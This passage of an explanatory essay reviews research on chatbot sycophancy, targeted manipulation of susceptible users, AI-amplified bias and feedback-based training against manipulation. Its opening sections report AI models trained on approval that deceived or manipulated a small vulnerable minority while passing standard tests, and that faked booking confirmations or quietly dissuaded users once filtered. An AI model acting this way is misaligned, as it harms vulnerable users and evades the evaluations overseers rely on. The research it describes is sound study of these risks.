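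### Why a small minority is enough

Most people would object to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs. The researchers therefore made only 2% of the users in the first situation susceptible. The model still learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else sound advice.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Ordinary users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. Susceptible users approve of honest advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

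| What the model does | Approvals from 980 ordinary users | Approvals from 20 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone honestly | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

A company can't rely on its ordinary users to keep the model honest with everyone. Encouraging all users would ruin the model's ratings, but encouraging only the susceptible ones gets 12 more approvals than honesty does, and training favours whatever gets more approvals. The model needs only some sign of which group a user belongs to. In the experiment, the susceptible users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, although the model could also tell the groups apart without this information.

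Such behaviour is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. A tester who writes like an independent adult would see only good advice.

The manipulation was also hard to prevent. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations helped in some situations. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users might never recognize such a question as manipulation, though they would eventually discover that they had no ticket after a false confirmation.

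Real people can also reward misleading or flattering answers. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' judgements led models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Neither case shows a model singling out susceptible people, so the evidence for such targeting comes from simulated users.

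### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery can weaken people's judgement even when nobody is trying to sell them anything. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

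The researchers also report that models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did, but this figure counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such a reply to fewer than a third of the 3,027 general advice questions. The reported gap on these questions was 47%, but it is unclear whether this is relative or in percentage points. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, so the models' rate could be about 57% if the gap is relative, or 86% if it is in percentage points.

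Two experiments tested how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which one person was in the wrong, followed by an AI reply that either supported or criticised that person. Participants then answered questions as if they were that person. Compared with those who read the critical reply, those who read the supportive one rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about 1.4 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This may mostly show that readers tend to accept the verdict they are given.

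The second experiment is more convincing. In it, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who had the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than those who had the non-sycophantic one, and half a point less willing to make amends. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these differences.

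The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct. They also measured only what people intended to do. Every participant talked with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic one making people more self-critical. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges the user.

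*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the version published in *Science* in 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion. In the 2025 version, people rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its model on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

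### Whether agreement makes people surer

Sycophantic advice left people more convinced that they were in the right about a conflict, but it is less clear whether agreement makes people surer of their opinions in general. In experiments in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed topics with more and less sycophantic versions of a chatbot. Their confidence rose by 0.38 points on average on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. Perhaps people become surer of a view simply by talking it through. But the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, which would make differences harder to find.

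Agreement is a poor reason for confidence, as the psychologist Peter Wason showed in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and let them test other sets of three. Many suspected that the rule was "even numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12, and learned that it fitted. But the rule was any three numbers in rising order, so they could discover their mistake only by trying a set they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 3. A chatbot that agrees with every suggestion gives its user more of the kind of confirmation that doesn't reveal mistakes.

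### Small biases that grow

People can also pick up a bias from an AI that learned it from other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people classified 53% as sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

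The network enlarged the bias because the answers were inconsistent. If answers were random except that 53% were "sad", a system would do best by always answering "sad", which would match 53% of them. Answering "sad" only 53% of the time would match about 50%. When the researchers trained the network on random answers with this slight bias, it called every set sad, but the bias stayed small when the answers were otherwise accurate.

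Next, new participants judged the faces, saw the biased network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also became more biased. They called 50% of the sets sad before working with the network and 61% by the last block of trials.

People did not have the same effect on one another. Participants who had studied other people's answers called 55% of the sets sad, and those who then saw these participants' answers did not become more biased over time. The network increased bias less when the researchers described it as a person, and people's answers increased bias somewhat when the researchers described them as an AI's. Both the network's consistency and people's respect for AI therefore seem to matter.

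The network was a simple classifier rather than a chatbot, and nobody told participants the right answers. The researchers ran the feedback loop only once, without training another network on the newly biased answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far the bias would grow. Glickman and Sharot also found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI, so the loop can help too.

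### Showing people that they were fooled

Feedback can also correct people's view of themselves. Many people believe that advertising fools others but not them. In 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether they could change this belief. They taught students to distinguish real experts in advertisements from people who only looked like experts. Afterwards, students found advertisements with fake experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive, so the lesson did more than make them distrust advertisements.

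In a later experiment, some students first rated an advertisement that featured a fake expert. The researchers then pointed to the students' answers and explained that if they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, they had been fooled. This made the students see that they were vulnerable, and they resisted fake experts best. Only telling students that they were vulnerable worked less well. The demonstration works much like the threat in McGuire's theory of inoculation, but it uses the person's own mistake.

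In 2021, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested whether people could learn to recognise advertisements aimed at their own personality. In two experiments with 828 people, filling in a short questionnaire about one personality trait improved accuracy by up to 26 percentage points. Accuracy rose even among participants who never saw their results, although people often cite the study as evidence for personal feedback. Reading a description of the trait did not help. Thinking about themselves seems to have been enough, perhaps because it gave participants something to compare the advertisements with.

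Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested feedback more directly. Participants either watched a video about cognitive biases, including anchoring, or played a computer game that let them make biased judgements, gave them feedback and had them practise. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. The games had larger effects overall, but they differed from the videos in several ways, so feedback may not be the only reason.

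A skill learned in a game is useful only if people apply it elsewhere. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues gave the training to 290 graduate students, who also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told them that the case tested for bias. Students who trained before solving the case were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. However, course timetables rather than random assignment determined who trained first, and the case was a classroom exercise. A 2021 review by Hans Korteling and colleagues found very few studies of whether the effects of such training last or carry over to other settings.

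### Fake phishing emails at work

Employers already give large numbers of people feedback on their own mistakes by sending staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. Anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method with more than 19,500 employees of a large hospital system in San Diego. Over eight months, the employer sent ten different fake emails. People in the control group who clicked a link saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other groups saw one of four lessons, which were either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them.

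The lessons lowered the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points (Heise, *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*). The wording of the emails mattered far more. Some emails fooled 1% or 2% of people, while others fooled more than 30%. Having recently completed the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

One reason is that each email led few people to a lesson. A typical email fooled 10% of staff, so the other 90% received no lesson from it, though more than half of staff clicked at least one link over the whole trial. People also paid little attention to the lessons. They left within ten seconds in over half of the sessions, and fewer than a quarter completed the lesson.

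People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email. If 10% would otherwise have clicked, about 8% would click after the lesson. But conscientious people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to check emails carefully, so the lesson may not have caused the difference. People who completed more of the static lessons were more likely to click later.

Some earlier results were more hopeful. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* found that staff at six hospitals were less likely to click after repeated campaigns. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reported that the share of employees who fell for an email dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But a decline over time may only mean that later emails were less convincing. Because Ho and colleagues found large differences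 between emails, such studies need an untrained group who receive the same ones.

Feedback may even make some people more careless. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Of those who clicked on one email and saw the lesson, 20% clicked on the next one, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Some people are always more likely to click, which could explain much of this gap. After adjusting for that, the paper estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

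Everybody who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people. The page's design also seemed to matter. Pages that explained how the email had played on emotions or shortcuts, and those that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase. Pages that marked warning signs on a copy of the email made it slightly larger. The employer did not choose the designs at random, so this evidence is only suggestive.

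### When feedback teaches

The studies suggest that people learn most from feedback when it is prompt, shows exactly what misled them, concerns their own mistakes and comes with repeated chances to do better. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Sagarin and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for using people's own mistakes, and the games support combining feedback with practice. None of the studies compared prompt feedback with the same feedback given a week later, so the case for promptness depends more on common sense.

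The hospital's tailored lessons met all these conditions, since they appeared immediately, discussed the email that had just fooled the reader and came back each time she failed again. They still achieved little, because most people closed the page. People in an experiment usually finish a game because they agreed to take part, whereas a nurse who clicks a link between patients has other things to do. Feedback also has to hold people's attention long enough for them to think about the mistake.

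### Why ordinary use teaches so little

People talk with chatbots often enough to get plenty of practice at resisting manipulation, but they rarely find out how well they did. A woman who buys an expensive home insurance policy on a chatbot's advice may never learn whether a cheaper one would have served her as well. Even if she does, nobody will show her which questions led her to the expensive one.

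People who consult an AI may not think they need to check its answers. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers in France and Italy found that when people could consult an AI that gave wrong answers, the share who said "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. Their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for correct answers barely helped.

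Arguing with a chatbot could provide some practice, but Tomaino's experiments suggest that people argue less with an AI than with a person. When they do object, winning may mislead them, because they can't learn which of their objections were good if the chatbot gives way to good and bad ones alike. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models faced objections to their correct answers about climate. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. When Illingworth repeated the exercise in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three gave way.

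Friends and colleagues often correct people when a flattering chatbot doesn't, since they remember what someone said last month and may tell her she was wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that people who get used to agreeable chatbots find human company more effortful. If so, they may hear fewer of these corrections.

A practice chatbot could supply the missing feedback. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, one group wrote their own example of manipulation before using the manipulative chatbot, but this did not detectably help them, and the exercise did not show them any mistakes of their own. In a fuller exercise, people would shop with a chatbot that secretly promoted one product. Immediately after choosing, they would see which product it was, how much more it cost than the best alternative, and which of the chatbot's remarks were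 meant to steer them toward it. They would then try again with a different chatbot, which might be honest, so that refusing every recommendation would not count as success.

The exercise should also penalize bad choices. Hospital staff who clicked on a fake phishing email faced no penalty and could close the lesson in seconds. Someone who had just lost £2 of her payment might read the explanation, but an experiment would have to test whether she also resisted the next chatbot better.
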